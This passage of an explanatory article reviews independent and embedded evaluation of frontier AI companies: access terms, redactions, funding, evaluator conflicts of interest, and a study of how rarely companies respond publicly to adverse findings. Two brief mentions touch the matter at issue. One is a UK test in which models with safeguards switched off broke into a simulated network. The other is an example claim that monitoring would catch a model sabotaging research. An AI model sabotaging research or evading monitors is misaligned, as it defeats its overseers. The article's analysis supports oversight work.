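- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
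- The company can't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on their funding even after reaching them.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to the data of customers and other third parties.

The condition on publication allows redactions, through a time-limited process, to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. Intellectual property is so broad a category that Anthropic could probably have used it to defend many of its redactions to METR's assessment. A stricter rule might let a company redact how it achieved a result but not the size of the result.

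The letter also leaves the choice of tests to the evaluators, so two companies could meet all five conditions and still produce reports that nobody could compare. The signatories accept that embedded evaluators should add to public transparency and broader access for researchers, not replace them.

### What the companies promised in autumn 2026

The Forum's letter responded to the companies' own calls for outside evaluators, citing posts by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and by Elon Musk. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

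That pledge leaves open who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and so would probably gain from a stricter rule.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 18 September, the same day as the Forum's letter. The consulting firm Accenture will test models and their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

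Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. If much of that work involves Claude, the partnership would fail the letter's condition about other significant business.

In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, though Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has held early talks with other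 organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors followed in November.

The terms have changed considerably since an earlier METR review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but two weeks later it heavily redacted METR's assessment of research speed. This was probably because the earlier review used only the company's internal Risk Report, whereas the later one drew on interviews and research data. Better access lets evaluators report more, including material the company may redact.

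*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states the resulting problem in its title. An evaluator can spend months in a company's office, and the public may still get only a conclusion. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests are especially useful here because an evaluator could run them again on the next model or at another company.

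Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around specific claims. A company might claim, for instance, that its monitoring would catch a model trying to sabotage research. The evaluator would then test the claim and publish the result, which would give readers a definite answer even if much of the evidence stayed private. But the company might choose claims that are easy to defend, so the evaluator should be able to add others. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may be of little use if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies largely disregard their findings.

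Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues propose levels of access that would give it a practical meaning.

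### A published government test

Governments can sometimes get access that the public lacks and publish clear results. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off. In every completed run, the models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity risk.

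OpenAI had assigned that rating itself, so the test gave outsiders an independent check on the company's safety judgement. The institute could also run the same network test on other companies' models, which would make the results comparable. An international network of government institutes has finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, which UK AISI expects to make evaluations more comparable.

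### Whether companies act on the findings

A published evaluation may still change nothing. In November 2026, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined how companies and governments responded to outside tests. Its four researchers, led by Stephen Casper, collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

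The researchers then narrowed these to 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding.

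They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% figure may include warnings that companies acted on. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, perhaps because an announcement would help attackers or invite lawsuits, or it may announce the fix without crediting the outsiders. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be about 57% instead of 14%. The study can't distinguish quiet repairs from neglect and limits its conclusion to the public evidence.

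Like the researchers, a customer who reads that a model gave dangerous advice in a test usually can't find out whether the company has fixed the problem. Evaluators could help by repeating the original test on later versions, though an improvement wouldn't prove that their report had caused it. A public register would be more informative. It could list each serious finding, the company's reply and the result of a retest, with sensitive details removed. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes.

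The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. The Belfer study illustrates part of this danger because it selected findings using the developers' own safety frameworks, so it could leave out a serious harm that those frameworks don't mention. An evaluator who checks only whether a company has followed its own policy could likewise miss harms that the policy omits.

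The Center for Democracy and Technology doesn't oppose outside assessment. Its chief technologist, Miranda Bogen, signed the Forum's letter, as did Casper. The letter's call for several evaluators with different expertise partly addresses the concern, but only if companies invite people who study everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones. A more hostile essay, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, argues that evaluations have ended up helping the companies by putting the burden of proof on people who think a model is dangerous. This risk is greatest where an evaluation can reassure the public but cannot delay a release.

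### The dispute over independence

In the sharpest criticism of the Forum, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through donors and people who move between jobs. For example, one METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of the standards group Guidelight had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

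People involved in the project replied by pointing to AEF-1, which did not reassure Bak-Coleman. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December, describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

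The wording of AEF-1 supports Bak-Coleman's point about employment. Its checklist question covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", which leaves out past jobs and job offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that METR had answered "No" to the question in its November assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He also found that a person credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention this.

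But section 2.4 of AEF-1 also sets a general requirement that evaluators clearly disclose potential conflicts "relevant to the evaluation". A job offer from the company under review would surely count. METR disclosed the job talks in the disclosure section of its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. The gap is therefore more in the checklist's questions than in the duty to disclose. The Forum could largely close it by asking about the past four years and any current job talks.

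Bak-Coleman is also right that AEF-1 doesn't bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Section 2.2 requires only that the company under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". His example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. But an investment isn't the same as control, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the example doesn't show that anyone has exploited this gap.

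A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* had earlier defended movement between companies and evaluators in general. The commenter argued that expertise is rare and that financial regulators also hire from the industry they regulate, so critics should object to specific bad decisions instead of personal connections. This is a good argument against banning former employees from evaluation work but a poor one against disclosure, because readers who don't know about a connection can't check particular decisions for bias.

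The commenter thought a better criticism was that evaluators might fear losing access if they spoke out. Bak-Coleman raises this too, and a disclosure rule can do little about that fear. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection from retaliation, but its examples are lawsuits and lost funding. A company could also retaliate by not inviting an evaluator back.

Longer access agreements would help. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends written access terms that last several years, and asks whether evaluators can publish, repeat and continue their work. It cites Kenya's part in an international test of AI agents, where the public record doesn't show how long access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to a company. A non-renewable term of several years would serve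 both purposes, since the evaluator would have no future invitation to lose, but each new team would have to learn how the company works.

Funding is harder to fix. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them internally. A small set of charities, companies and governments paid for much of the rest, and the funders sometimes included the developer of the model being tested. The study covers only evaluations that developers chose to cite, so it may miss evaluators whose results they preferred to leave out.

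The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. If companies paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the evaluators, a company could no longer reward a friendly evaluator with more work. The clearinghouse would still need each company's permission to test internal models, unless a law required companies to give evaluators access.
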